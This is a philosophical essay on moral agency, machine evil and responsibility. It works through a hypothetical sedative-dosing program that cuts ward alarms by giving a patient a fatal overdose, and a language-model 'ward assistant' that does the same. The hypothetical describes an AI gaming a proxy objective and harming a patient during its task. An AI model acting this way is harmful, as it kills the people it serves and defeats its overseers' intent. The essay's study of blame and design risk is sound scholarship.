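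In a murder trial, the prosecution would want to know more than what the camera recorded, such as what H had written to friends and whether H had lied about the dose. The authors reply that nobody can look directly into a mind, and that intentions matter only later, when we ask whether the agent was responsible. They are right that we have to infer what other people intend. But this further evidence might soon tell H and W apart, and they give no reason to consider only the footage.

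*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) makes a related objection by separating the user's view of a program from the designer's. Suppose the program is controlled by a table of rules that nothing can modify. The paper argues that, from the designer's view, such a program differs from a human being. It is not a moral agent, and its designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

If the dosing program's developers stopped training it before they delivered it, nothing that happens on the ward will change its rules, so by the 2004 test it is not an agent. If it goes on learning, it passes the test, but only for people who can't see how it works. For a hospital that obtained the full code, the program could stop being an agent even though the code had not changed. Floridi and Sanders accept that agency is relative to a level of abstraction, but deny that all levels are equally good,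 because people can compare them by how well they serve a purpose. If the purpose is to find out who could have prevented the man's death, the designer's level seems better.

### A threshold for the dosing program

Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to decide whether an agent is good or evil. We choose some observable quantities, a function that turns them into a single value, and a limit for that value, which they call the tolerance. The agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the limit and morally evil if any action violates it. When the agent is a machine, the function can be an exact formula, but people still have to choose the tolerance by ethical judgement.

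Suppose, using invented figures, that a ward limits a sedative to 5 milligrams an hour. The program is good as long as it never exceeds that rate for any patient. A program that gives 4 milligrams an hour for 9,999 hours and 12 milligrams in the next hour is evil.

The paper's test for an email filter is more lenient, allowing it to misplace a fixed percentage of messages. If the ward's program were similarly allowed to exceed the maximum in 0.1% of hours, one hour in 10,000 would be well within the tolerance, and the program would count as morally good even though the man had died.

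A single maximum is also too crude. A frail patient might stop breathing at 3 milligrams an hour, while a dying patient in great pain might need 8. The program could kill the first patient and still count as good, then count as evil for relieving the second. The ward could fix this by dividing each dose by the right maximum for that patient, *m*, and setting the tolerance at 1. If *m* is 2.5 for the frail patient and 10 for the dying one, their doses give 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2, which exceeds the tolerance, and 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, which doesn't. But someone has to choose *m* for every patient, and nearly all the medical and moral judgement goes into that choice.

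The result also depends on where we measure the dose. Suppose the program requests 12 milligrams an hour, but the pump can deliver no more than 5. The program is good if we judge it by the dose delivered, but evil if we judge it by the dose requested. The hospital would be wise to record the requests, since they show what the program tends to do. Thresholds are useful because a hospital must decide in advance what it will not accept in order to set them. But we can't use them to discover what is evil, only to check whether a machine has broken a standard that people have set.

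Thresholds work less well for people. Suppose a nurse tries to kill someone with a sedative, but a colleague has swapped it for saline. She passes a test based on the delivered dose because she delivers no sedative. Floridi and Sanders don't claim that a formula could cover everything relevant about a human being, and they say thresholds for human conduct usually rest on some form of consensus.

Critics worry that an account like this will count thermostats and viruses as wrongdoers. An ordinary hospital thermostat would not count, because it is neither autonomous nor adaptive. The two authors imagine a future thermostat that monitors patients and regulates its own criteria, and they would call it good if it kept the patients' well-being close enough to what they want. The 2001 paper lists software viruses among autonomous agents, but a virus that never learns would not meet the later requirement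 of adaptability. Even a machine that meets all the requirements is not a wrongdoer in the ordinary sense, since it breaches no duty.

A further worry is that the threshold leaves out the earlier requirement that the damage be severe, so an email filter could be morally bad for misplacing too many messages. The paper describes a noughts and crosses program that behaves unethically if it keeps losing, since customers might get bored and the product might fail, though it admits that the example is a little contrived. It would be better to restore the severity requirement.

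### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders take seriously the objection that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. They agree that it would be, and reply by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an evil if it is the source of that evil, but it is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states, which make praise and blame appropriate. Oedipus was accountable for killing his father and marrying his mother, but he was not responsible, because he did all he could to avoid both. Similarly, a search-and-rescue dog is a source of good, even though the search is only a game to the dog.

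In this sense, calling the program accountable for the overdose means only that the overdose came from it, not that the program owes anyone an explanation. Himma uses "accountability" in the ordinary sense and thinks it applies only to conscious beings. To that extent the disagreement is about the word, since neither he nor his opponents would blame the program.

Floridi and Sanders propose three sanctions for an evil machine, in increasing order of severity: monitoring and modifying it, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, and deleting it without a backup. They compare these to antivirus software repairing, quarantining or deleting an infected file. The hospital could have the dosing program retrained on a different score, disconnect it from the pumps and run it only on old records, or erase every copy. Floridi and Sanders don't regard re-engineering a machine as punishment.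 Someone who cared only about expected harm would choose from the same options, for much the same reasons.

Another advantage of their view, according to Floridi and Sanders, is that it removes the pressure to find a human culprit at any cost. Large teams write software, often with components from elsewhere, and other people maintain it for years. Sometimes no individual has done anything wrong, and it would be unjust to pick a junior programmer to take the blame. But "the program did it" is also a convenient excuse for a company. Floridi and Sanders insist that people who create artificial agents are responsible for looking after them. This duty is general, so the man's family would still need someone to trace his death to a particular failure to meet it.

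### Johnson's reply

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson calls it "dangerous" to separate machines from their makers. She argues that doing so encourages people to think that technology develops by a logic of its own, and so discourages them from intervening.

Johnson tests computers against the usual account of action, in which an agent has an internal mental state that causes a bodily movement, and the movement has an effect on someone who can be helped or harmed by it. She thinks computers can meet every condition except the mental state, which has to include an intention to act that arises from the agent's freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Each has a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not, because only John formed the intention to shoot.

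Johnson calls computers moral entities, not morally neutral objects, because people deliberately design them to respond in certain ways. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child who steps on it many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended to kill that child, but the designer made it explode under pressure and the soldiers chose where to put it. Johnson sees the death as the joint result of the designer, the mine and the soldiers, and thinks we should evaluate all three.

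She holds the same view of programs that learn. She describes a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and gets better at it with practice, until its designer and user no longer know exactly how it works. She says their ignorance shows only that they were taking a risk. The same could be true of the overdose. The developers let a program look for any way of reducing alarms, and the hospital connected it to pumps full of sedative. Both were taking a risk with patients, even if neither foresaw how the program would reduce alarms. This description seems more accurate than the one about parents and children.

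But Johnson's examples are unusually favourable to her. People make landmines to kill and worms to break into computers, whereas the developers of the dosing program only wanted fewer alarms. We can use her view to decide whose conduct to examine, but not how much blame they deserve. Suppose the developers had tested the program for years, warned the hospital about every known danger and installed a dose limit that failed for reasons nobody could have foreseen. An investigator might then find that neither the designers nor the users did anything wrong. The category of artificial evil is most useful in cases like this, where the program has caused a terrible and needless death and there may be no moral evil to reduce it to.

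Johnson also says that computers can never be independent moral agents. One of her reasons is that we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom. This is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents, but it doesn't show that they never can be.

A change of vocabulary might satisfy both sides. Brey (2014) uses the term "moral factors" for the components of a network that have moral implications, as an alternative to calling artefacts moral agents. The dosing program, the alarm score and the shortage of nurses on the night shift could all be moral factors in the man's death without anyone considering them culpable.

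### How a machine appears to people

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, objects that Floridi and Sanders lower the threshold for moral agency and so give up the common intuition that human beings have a special relation to morality. He also criticizes the standard account for making responsibility depend on mental states that nobody can prove another being has. He proposes looking instead at how a machine appears to the people who deal with it.

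Coeckelbergh argues that we already treat each other on the basis of appearance. We hold colleagues to their promises without first establishing that they have free will. Courts try to reconstruct a crime by imagining the positions of the criminal and the victim, and people treat their dogs as if they had thoughts and a will. Coeckelbergh calls responsibility ascribed on the basis of appearance "virtual responsibility." He adds that it should lead only to virtual blame and punishment, if it leads to any.

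The dosing program appears on the ward as a number on a pump, and few nurses would see it as an agent. If the same program ran in a humanoid robot that talked to patients in a gentle voice while adjusting the drip, people would be justified, on Coeckelbergh's view, in ascribing more virtual responsibility to the robot, even though the software, the dose and the death would be the same. This might give manufacturers a reason to make their products look human.

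Coeckelbergh can reply that some ways of ascribing responsibility are better than others, and some reconstructions of a crime more adequate. But a reconstruction is adequate because it correctly describes what the accused knew and wanted. A jury has only appearances, which it uses as evidence about the accused's mind, so its verdict can be wrong even if everyone in the courtroom found it convincing. His account may therefore be more useful for predicting how people will respond to a machine than for deciding how they should respond.

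### What "evil" adds to "dangerous"

In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) warns against rejecting a moral theory because it is counterintuitive. He notes that people accept that whales are not fish and that the Earth moves round the sun, yet tend to treat odd-sounding claims in ethics as silly or immoral. This is a fair point, but biologists had good reason to reclassify whales, because the new category explained more about them than the old one. We can ask whether a category of evil that includes both a dosing program's overdose and a torturer's acts also explains more than the category it would replace.

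The word "evil" expresses something that "dangerous" can't. Danger concerns what may happen next. Once the hospital has erased the program, it is no longer dangerous, but the overdose was still evil in Floridi and Sanders's sense. Some dangerous things also do justified damage, as chemotherapy does. To call the overdose evil is to say that the man should not have suffered it, which an estimate of future deaths can't express. His family might well feel that a report on the program's risk rating had missed the point. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) recognised that it is not unusual to judge machines in this way.

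"Severe and unjustified harm", however, would express the same judgement without the word "evil", which most people reserve for the worst human conduct. If an investigator told the family that the program had done something evil, the family might look for malice that was never there, or stop looking for the people who chose the alarm score.

More strangely, the definition makes the nurse's overdose and the program's equally evil, because both did the same damage to the man. The fact that she wanted him dead matters only when we then ask whether she was responsible. Anyone who thinks that her wanting him dead is part of what she did to him will feel that the definition leaves out the worst part of her act.

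## The view that harm by a moral agent is different in kind

A person can agree that the man loses as much in all three versions of the overdose case and still think that the nurse did something to him that the valve and the program did not. The best-known argument for this is Strawson's, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). He begins by pointing out that someone who treads on his hand by accident, while trying to help him, may hurt him as much as someone who does it out of contempt or a wish to injure him. But he would generally resent the contempt or malice in a way that he would not resent the accident.

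Gratitude works similarly. On Strawson's view, we have reason to be grateful to a person who sets out to help us, but not to one whose plans benefit us by accident. Suppose the dosing program kept the alarms quiet and so gave the patient in the next bed his first good night's sleep in a week. He might be very glad, but it would be odd for him to thank the program.

### What resentment responds to

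Strawson traces the reactive attitudes to people's demand that others show them some goodwill, or at least not treat them with malice or indifference. An injury suggests that somebody may have ignored that demand. Indignation is resentment on another person's behalf, and guilt is the reaction to having failed others oneself. A porter who never met the man can be indignant about his murder, and the nurse may come to feel guilty.

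People who take the objective attitude towards someone stop making the demand. They may fear him, pity him or even love him in some ways, but they can't resent or forgive him. Strawson writes that they can fight him or negotiate with him, but can't quarrel or reason with him. Engineers can likewise retrain the dosing program but can't reproach it.

The objective attitude is also useful with ordinary adults. A manager who studies which nurses make the most mistakes at the end of a double shift takes this attitude toward them, which may make patients safer. But Strawson doubts that people could take it toward everyone all the time, because they would have to give up ordinary human relationships along with resentment.

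Strawson challenged the assumption that a response to harm should aim only to reduce harm. He was writing about philosophers who defended blame and punishment as effective ways to regulate behaviour. He accepted that they have this effect, but wrote that "our practices do not merely exploit our natures, they express them." He thought the defence treated all offenders as things to manage and left out what people mean when they condemn a murderer.

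Consequences can still matter on this view. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's position as avowedly consequentialist, and Strawson himself allowed that people may have good reason to drop a practice of blaming or punishing if it turns out not to work as they believed. A follower of Strawson can therefore agree with Yampolskiy about dose limits and sealed environments, while holding that there is more to say about the nurse.

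In *The Common Law*, the American jurist Holmes remarks that even a dog can tell a person who stumbles over it from a person who kicks it. He was explaining why early English law dealt mainly with intentional violence. He thought that legal procedure grew out of vengeance, and that people seek vengeance when they believe somebody has wronged them.

A defender of the capability argument can explain the dog's reaction without mentioning wrongs. Someone who kicks a dog will probably kick it again, while someone who stumbles over it probably won't, so resentment might just be a way of tracking who is likely to do more harm. To test this, we need a case in which no further harm is possible. Suppose a woman reads a dead colleague's diary and learns that he deliberately destroyed her application for promotion, which she had always thought was lost through a clerical error. She has lost nothing more,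 and he can't do it again, but she now has something to resent. Resentment may have evolved because it helped people avoid enemies, but that wouldn't show that hers is a mistake.

Anger at lifeless things is a more awkward case for Strawson. Holmes notes that even civilised people kick a door that has pinched their finger, and he quotes the Athenian orator Aeschines on the custom of banishing stones and pieces of steel that had killed someone. But Holmes thinks such anger would have been brief at most if people had not imagined the objects as persons. If so, people who punished a tree for falling on someone were mistaken about what the tree was, and their anger is not evidence that resentment is appropriate towards something without a will.

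Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, raises a more serious challenge. Nobody can observe another person's reasons directly, so on this account blame influences only behaviour. It does this by attaching an unpleasant feeling to what someone did. People who mind what others think of them learn to follow the rules, whether or not they come to care about the reasons behind those rules. Gogoshin concludes that a robot that reliably followed moral rules could be a morally responsible agent.

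In Gogoshin's example, a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match in a sports bar. The friend resents him when he learns why. If the man had been in hospital instead, the friend would have missed out on the same help but had no reason for resentment. Gogoshin may be right about how blame changes people, but the friend is reacting to what he has learned about the man's priorities. The dosing program would be a poor candidate for responsibility even on Gogoshin's account, since it didn't follow the rules.

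### What a wrong conveys

The philosophers Jeffrie Murphy and Jean Hampton developed an account of what people resent, in which a wrongful act both harms the victim and conveys something about him. Murphy thought that a wrongdoer in effect tells the victim that he counts for less than she does. Hampton held that nobody can lower another person's worth, but that a wrongdoer acts as if the victim's worth were lower and so damages the acknowledgement it should receive. The nurse killed the man because she wanted him dead, and so treated his life as hers to dispose of, whereas the valve conveyed nothing about him.

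One difficulty is that the man was unconscious and never received the message. In *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines someone who attacks two women in the street in identical ways, but one of them has such low self-esteem that she thinks she deserves it. If disrespect depended on how the victim felt, the attacker would have disrespected her less, which seems plainly wrong. The nurse can likewise wrong a man who never finds out what she did.

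Lazar argues that an injury, meaning a violation of someone's rights, consists of a harm and a wrong, which can vary separately. If a man punches two people and breaks one's nose but only bruises the other's cheek, he harms them unequally but shows them the same disrespect. If he breaks one nose on purpose and another through carelessness, the harm is the same but the deliberate blow is more disrespectful. Lazar concludes that compensation can't repair the wrong, and that an apology may not repair the harm.

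Strawson's demand rules out indifference as well as malice, but indifference is insulting only when it comes from someone who could have cared and who owed the victim some consideration. A flood's indifference to the people it drowns is not an insult, because a flood can't care about anyone. Before we can say that the program disregarded the man when it predicted his death and gave it no weight, we would have to show that it was capable of regard for him, and a weight of zero in a calculation doesn't show that.

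Forgiveness also depends on this capacity. Strawson explains that a person who asks for forgiveness admits that her conduct showed an attitude that others could properly resent, and she gives up that attitude. The person who forgives accepts this and gives up the resentment. The man's widow could forgive the nurse if the nurse repented. Engineers might stop the program from ever killing again by retraining it on a better score, but it would not have admitted anything, so the widow would have no repentance to accept.

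Hampton came to believe that punishment should vindicate the victim by denying what the wrongdoer's act implied about the victim's worth. *Public Apologies* applies her account to official apologies and argues that some of them can do this too. A murder verdict could vindicate the nurse's victim in this way. An inquest into the stuck valve might establish the cause and lead to a recall, but it would have no such message to deny, because a valve's failure implies nothing about anyone's worth.

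### A rescuer who can save only one

If a murder involves a wrong as well as a death, preventing a murder might matter more than preventing an equally deadly malfunction. Suppose a nurse has turned up one patient's pump in order to kill him, a program has set a lethal dose on another patient's pump, and a doctor can reach only one pump in time. The patients are equally ill and have equally good lives ahead of them, and neither the nurse nor the program will get another chance to hurt anyone.

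The simplest argument for going to the nurse's victim is that this rescue would prevent a death and might also prevent a wrong, while the other would prevent only a death. Lazar holds that harm and wrong each provide independent reasons against violating someone's rights. He also thinks that the reasons against injuring people help determine how much effort a society should devote to preventing injuries. The patient might also care that his death would be a murder. Another argument is that stopping the nurse would save her from having killed someone.

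Lazar mentions that injuries can also spread fear, upset people's plans and set a bad example. These effects may give us a reason to favour the nurse's victim, but only a slight one. A fatal error by a program could frighten patients in every hospital that uses it, while few people would worry about a murderer whom the police had already caught.

Suppose the doctor counts preventing a murder as worth 10% more than preventing an equally bad death from a malfunction. She would then value saving ten people from murderers the same as saving eleven from machines. She would also prefer a 92% chance of saving the nurse's victim to the certainty of saving the program's, because 0.92 × 1.1 = 1.012, slightly more than 1. She would be passing up a certain rescue because nobody hated the program's victim, and he could fairly object to that.

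*What a way to go*, a forum post, argues that the wrong should get no extra weight. In its example, a razor-sharp wire at neck height will kill a passer-by, and doctors will use his organs to save five patients. In one version a freak wind blew the wire into place, and in another a person put it there. The post argues that everything is the same in both versions for the six people whose lives are at stake, and concludes that putting the wire there would be right. Many people would reject that conclusion, but they could still agree that a stranger with wire cutters should hurry just as much in either version.

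In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the distinction between killing and letting die by imagining Wilfred, a man who faces death in an avalanche. Wilfred would give up nothing he values to ensure that a bystander had failed to save him instead of causing the avalanche, because he would lose his life and his family either way. Carlsmith allows that Wilfred might have reason to care about being wronged, but says this can't explain why killing is worse, because it assumes that killing is wrong and letting die is not.

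That reply is less effective against the nurse's victim, because he can object to her contempt for him without first settling how wrong her act was. But he would probably refuse a slightly lower chance of survival in return for a guarantee that any death would be accidental. If he wouldn't accept even a small risk to his own life to avoid being killed with contempt, his preference is a poor reason for the doctor to let another patient die.

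The additive argument also overstates how much of the wrong the doctor would prevent. By the time the doctor arrives, the nurse has already turned up the pump because she wants her patient dead. Stopping the drug would prevent his death, but it wouldn't undo her attempt to kill him. A friend who talked her out of it that afternoon would have prevented the wrong itself. That would have been worth doing even if the pump had been empty, which suggests that preventing a wrong has some value apart from preventing harm.

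Philosophers disagree about whether bystanders should care about other people's wrongdoing in this way. *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) endorses Kieran Setiya's argument that, in general, if you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want anyone else to do so either. *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) also rejects the view that bystanders should hope that someone will wrongly kill one person to save five. *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* (Cox and Hammerton 2021) replies that Setiya's proposal fails to capture some features of the rules against such killings. But even if Setiya is right, his principle implies only that the doctor should hope the nurse doesn't kill her patient. The doctor should also hope the program doesn't kill the other patient, and Setiya's principle doesn't settle which one she should save.

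If wrongs are simply bad events to minimise, the additive argument has the uncomfortable implication that we should sometimes commit one wrong to prevent more. The philosopher Alec Walen imagines a madman who will kill five hostages unless someone kills a particular stranger and brings him her body. Suppose someone refuses because using a person as a means is so terrible. They must then count the madman's five killings as at least as terrible, since he would be using the hostages to show that his threats are serious. Adding up the wrongs would favour killing the stranger. Lazar takes a similar lesson from the film *Minority Report*, in which one murder makes it possible to prevent thousands. He denies that we should treat violations of rights as occurrences to minimise, though he admits that each side can only assert its own intuition.

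This suggests that one can believe the nurse's act is different in kind without favouring her victim. The wrong is above all a reason for the nurse not to kill him. It can also justify others in condemning her afterwards, but it does not make his life more worth saving than anyone else's. The doctor could reasonably use the wrong to break a tie, but tossing a coin seems better because it gives both patients an equal chance. If the doctor could save either two people from the program or one from the nurse, she should save the two.

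### Which responses need a wrongdoer

When the aim is to prevent another death or stop the machine, moral agency matters mainly as evidence about what will work. A hospital can appeal to a nurse's conscience but not to a program's, though it would have to stop the drug whichever was delivering it.

Compensation doesn't depend on finding someone who deserves resentment. In *Reparative Justice* (2018), the philosopher Erin Kelly argues that people can be at fault enough to owe repair without being fully culpable for the harm. She considers people fully culpable only when they meet the conditions that would make retributive feelings appropriate, including a capacity to understand. A hospital that was slightly careless in checking the program might therefore owe the family a great deal of money without deserving much anger.

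Only a moral agent can apologise, but the agent need not have done wrong. Kiener's careful lorry driver can apologise without admitting fault, while the nurse would have to say much more, because she would be asking for forgiveness.

Blame depends most on agency, and so does punishment if it expresses condemnation, as Strawson thought. Neither is an appropriate response to the program unless it had duties to the man and could be to blame for breaching them.

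### What the machine's victim can resent

This view seems to leave the program's victims worse off in one respect. They may have suffered as much as the nurse's victim, but they have no murderer to resent, however much outrage experiments find that people feel towards machines. One reply is that they should look at the people behind the program, whose disregard the death may express even if it expresses nothing about the program's attitude.

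The reply works when somebody could have foreseen the danger and done something about it. Lazar holds that even a careless violation of someone's rights shows some disrespect for the victim, though less than a deliberate one. The careless person failed to take seriously her duty of care to the victim, even though she didn't pick him out. A developer who ignored a ward sister's warning about the program is a clear example, because she was willing to risk the man's life for her product, even if she wished him no harm.

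The hospital might have shown disregard as well. Perhaps its managers bought the program to cut the night shift and never asked what it did to patients who stopped setting off alarms. The man's family could resent that decision even though the managers were asleep when he died. Some critics of autonomous weapons go further and hold that letting a machine decide to kill someone is itself an affront to human dignity.

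Holmes describes a similar argument about dangerous animals. If an animal known to be ferocious escapes and injures a neighbour, the owner may have to pay even though he was not negligent when it escaped. Lawyers explained this by saying he had been heedless in keeping such an animal at all. Holmes gives this as an example of how people find new reasons for rules whose original purpose they have forgotten, so it is weak evidence about what the owner deserves. But it shows how the relevant carelessness can come long before the accident. The managers' mistake may have been connecting the program to the pumps rather than overlooking a reading on the night the man died.

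Even then, the disregard may be small compared with the loss. Suppose two hospitals were equally careless in checking the program, but a patient died in only one of them. On Lazar's account, the amount of damage doesn't affect the degree of disrespect, so the managers of both hospitals showed their patients the same disregard. The dead patient's family will probably be far angrier than the patients at the other hospital, since, as Strawson observes, the strength of indignation usually depends partly on the size of the injury. The family is right to be angry at the managers, but may be angrier than the managers deserve.

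The reply fails when nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the death. Lazar imagines a hiker who calls out to a friend and starts an avalanche that injures someone else. If nobody could reasonably have expected the avalanche, she caused the injury without disrespecting the victim. The same would be true of developers and managers who took every reasonable precaution but missed a danger no one could have found. If the family still wants someone punished, philosophers call this a retribution gap.

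A family in that position can still grieve, demand a full explanation and seek compensation. Having someone to hate might help them, but this would not justify blaming a developer who had done nothing wrong. If the company then hid the program's records from them, they would have reason to resent the concealment, though still not the death.

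## Whether an AI system can be a moral agent

If a machine could be a moral agent, a victim's family might have someone to resent even when the developers and managers had done nothing wrong. A program that does little more than adjust doses to keep alarms quiet is a poor candidate. A better candidate is a language model that reads the patients' notes, discusses them with the nurses and sets the doses. We will call it the ward assistant. Suppose one night it writes in a man's notes that he is distressed and needs rest, then gives him a fatal dose.

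### The capacities usually required

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, the philosopher Jen Semler (2025) describes a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action: roughly, something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She examines four capacities that moral agency seems to require.

A moral agent has to be able to act, not merely behave. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. A nurse who turns up a pump because she wants the patient dead acts intentionally, but one who knocks the dial with her elbow does not.

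A moral agent also needs moral concepts, such as wrongness. Toddlers can act but lack these concepts. Having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly, so someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that dogs are scary and cats are cute. Semler adds that a moral agent should be able to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. On a hospital ward, for example, it would recognize that the rule against killing patients differs in kind from the rule about uniforms.

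Responsiveness to moral reasons is the capacity to recognise moral considerations and change one's conduct because of them. Semler divides it into three parts, which require the agent to notice what is morally relevant, treat it as a reason for or against doing something, and be able to change its decision accordingly. The ward assistant would have all three if it noticed that a patient was barely breathing, treated this as a reason not to give another dose, and withheld the dose. If it recorded the shallow breathing but gave the dose anyway, it might have only the first.

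Finally, a moral agent has to understand why acts are right or wrong. Someone could follow a moral rulebook without understanding any of it. Semler borrows tests for this understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and work out the verdict from the reasons or the reasons from the verdict. She can also do this for similar cases. If the assistant understood why it is wrong to sedate a man to keep the ward quiet, it should be able to work out why it is wrong to discharge him too early for the same purpose.

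Himma divides the knowledge of right and wrong into similar abilities. An agent must be able to use moral concepts, grasp basic principles, spot the facts that make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases. So he and Semler largely agree about what a moral agent can do, but they disagree about whether anything without consciousness could do it.

### Semler's case for agency without consciousness

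Semler uses "consciousness" to mean the felt quality of experience, such as the way pain hurts. She accepts that a moral agent needs consciousness in a thinner sense, in which information is available for memory and reasoning. She then looks for a reason that any of the four capacities would require felt experience.

Action doesn't seem to require conscious feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, so she takes her passport to Zurich, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting.

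Moral concepts are harder, because the concept of pain seems to depend on having felt pain. Semler replies that we use a third-person concept when we think about other people's pain. Something that knew everything about pain except how it feels would know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this would be enough for it to know its obligations.

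Feelings often alert people to moral reasons but also mislead them, and people can get the same information in other ways. A nurse can learn from a patient's chart that he is in pain. Semler argues that if someone made a series of flexible, sensible moral decisions, and we then learned that no feelings had influenced those decisions, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to moral reasons.

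The most difficult objection is that a moral agent must have felt something, though perhaps not every kind of suffering, to have moral understanding. Semler answers that people often understand the moral importance of experiences they can't draw on. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters, and people can know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without being able to imagine its suffering. She admits that everyone in these examples is conscious. No known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents now have to explain what feeling would add to moral understanding.

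Her examples show that people can do without particular experiences, but not that they could do without all of them. Someone who has never eaten a mango can learn a lot from a comparison with peaches, provided they have tasted a peach. Similarly, people who have never been refugees may rely on their own experience of fear or of losing a home. Still, it is fair to ask what a being that passed all of Hills's tests would fail to understand.

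In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents because they have no mental states, and so cannot act intentionally, and because they have only a minimal level of the moral competence required. The thesis also distinguishes beings whose acts can be morally wrong from those who can be held responsible for what they do, while most discussions treat the two as one. If a being can act wrongly without being responsible, a future ward assistant might wrong a patient even though nobody could properly blame it.

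### What a being without feelings would lack

Himma would not hold a machine accountable if it couldn't feel pride or shame. Semler accepts that some responses to such a machine would be out of place. For example, praising it to make it happy would be pointless. But she holds that it would still deserve praise if it helped a stranger because doing so was right. They disagree about whether being responsible for an act requires being able to feel other people's response to it.

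If the murderous nurse suffered a brain injury after the killing and could no longer feel shame, punishing her might be pointless, but she would still be to blame for the murder. So someone can remain blameworthy after losing the capacity for shame. Himma could reply that she had the capacity when she killed the man, whereas the ward assistant may never have it.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a being must be able to feel to be a moral agent at all, before any question of praise or blame arises. Her moral zombies donate to charity, protect the vulnerable and betray their friends just as people do, but they feel nothing. She thinks we can imagine such creatures, but not as moral agents, because a being that feels nothing values nothing and so can't act for moral reasons. In her view, algorithms behave like these zombies in some ways. An algorithm's "values"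 would be at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. She argues that the strain on the woman's arms is merely an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Similarly, Véliz doubts that a zombie standing on someone's foot moves because of the pain, even if it moves when she tells it that this hurts. People have what she calls an internal moral lab. They imagine injuring someone, remember what pain is like, and flinch.

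Véliz and Semler disagree about whether caring requires feeling. Véliz follows Hume in holding that belief alone doesn't move anyone to act morally, and she thinks a felt emotion is also needed. Semler relies on a modern theory, also named after Hume, that defines a desire by how it combines with belief to produce action. On this theory, a machine could want people to be well off without feeling anything.

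Many psychopaths are intelligent but lack guilt and sympathy. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion doesn't produce moral agency. Semler replies that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or may lack moral agency because they govern themselves poorly in other ways. Psychopaths' behaviour is compatible with both Véliz's view and Semler's.

Véliz also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on her theory of caring. She says a machine working from instructions can pursue only stand-ins for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer might tell it never to make them cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but eventually the machine would meet a case nobody had listed.

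This describes the original dosing program well, since its developers used alarms as a stand-in for trouble on the ward. It less clearly describes the ward assistant, which would have learned from a vast range of human writing instead of a list of rules and exceptions. Researchers can test whether such a system copes with unlisted cases.

### An engineered history

Himma writes that a person has not freely chosen what he does if someone else has drugged him into an irresistible rage. Hakli and Mäkelä raise a related worry about machines in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, but claim that the robot might still not be responsible, because engineers gave it these capacities.

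Their argument relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves her long days at the office and approves of them when she reflects on her life. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

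Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in Beth's position. A robot that learns needs an initial objective, such as a reward to maximise, or it would have no motive to do anything. Its designers choose that objective, and the robot can't get rid of it. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with a man whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and ends up a peace activist.

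Human beings don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that whether a cause outside a person undermines autonomy depends on the kind of cause. But they also say that a cause can undermine autonomy without being an agent. That makes it hard to see why evolution doesn't undermine human autonomy, since it gave people an aversion to pain that they never chose and can't shed. The soldier may have become a pacifist only because he started with a capacity for sympathy that he didn't choose.

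This dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about consciousness. Semler asks what a being can do now, while Hakli and Mäkelä also ask how it gained that ability. That history seems relevant to blame. If the dean's brainwashers had turned a kind nurse into a killer, many people would blame them more than her. The ward assistant's developers differ from the brainwashers in that they may not have intended, or even known about, the values it ended up with.

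### Sampling and choosing

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, by the computer scientist Joseph Keshet (2026), addresses language models specifically. A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the system then usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, so the same question can receive different answers. Suppose the ward assistant assigns a 70% probability to raising a dose and 30% to holding it. In ten identical cases it would hold the dose about three times, and nothing about those three patients would explain why it spared them.

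Keshet argues that such variation is not choice. In his view, responsible agents commit themselves to what they do, which requires that their thoughts mean something to them and that they can regard their actions as their own. Someone who thinks there is a dog in a yard is mistaken if there isn't one, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet likens language models to the thermometer. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking one in another conversation, without regarding either statement as binding.

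He is right that randomness doesn't make anything an agent, but it doesn't prevent agency either. Developers can remove the random draw by having a model always take the most probable next piece of text, and it would still be an open question whether the model chooses. His argument therefore depends on the claim that a model's states mean nothing to it.

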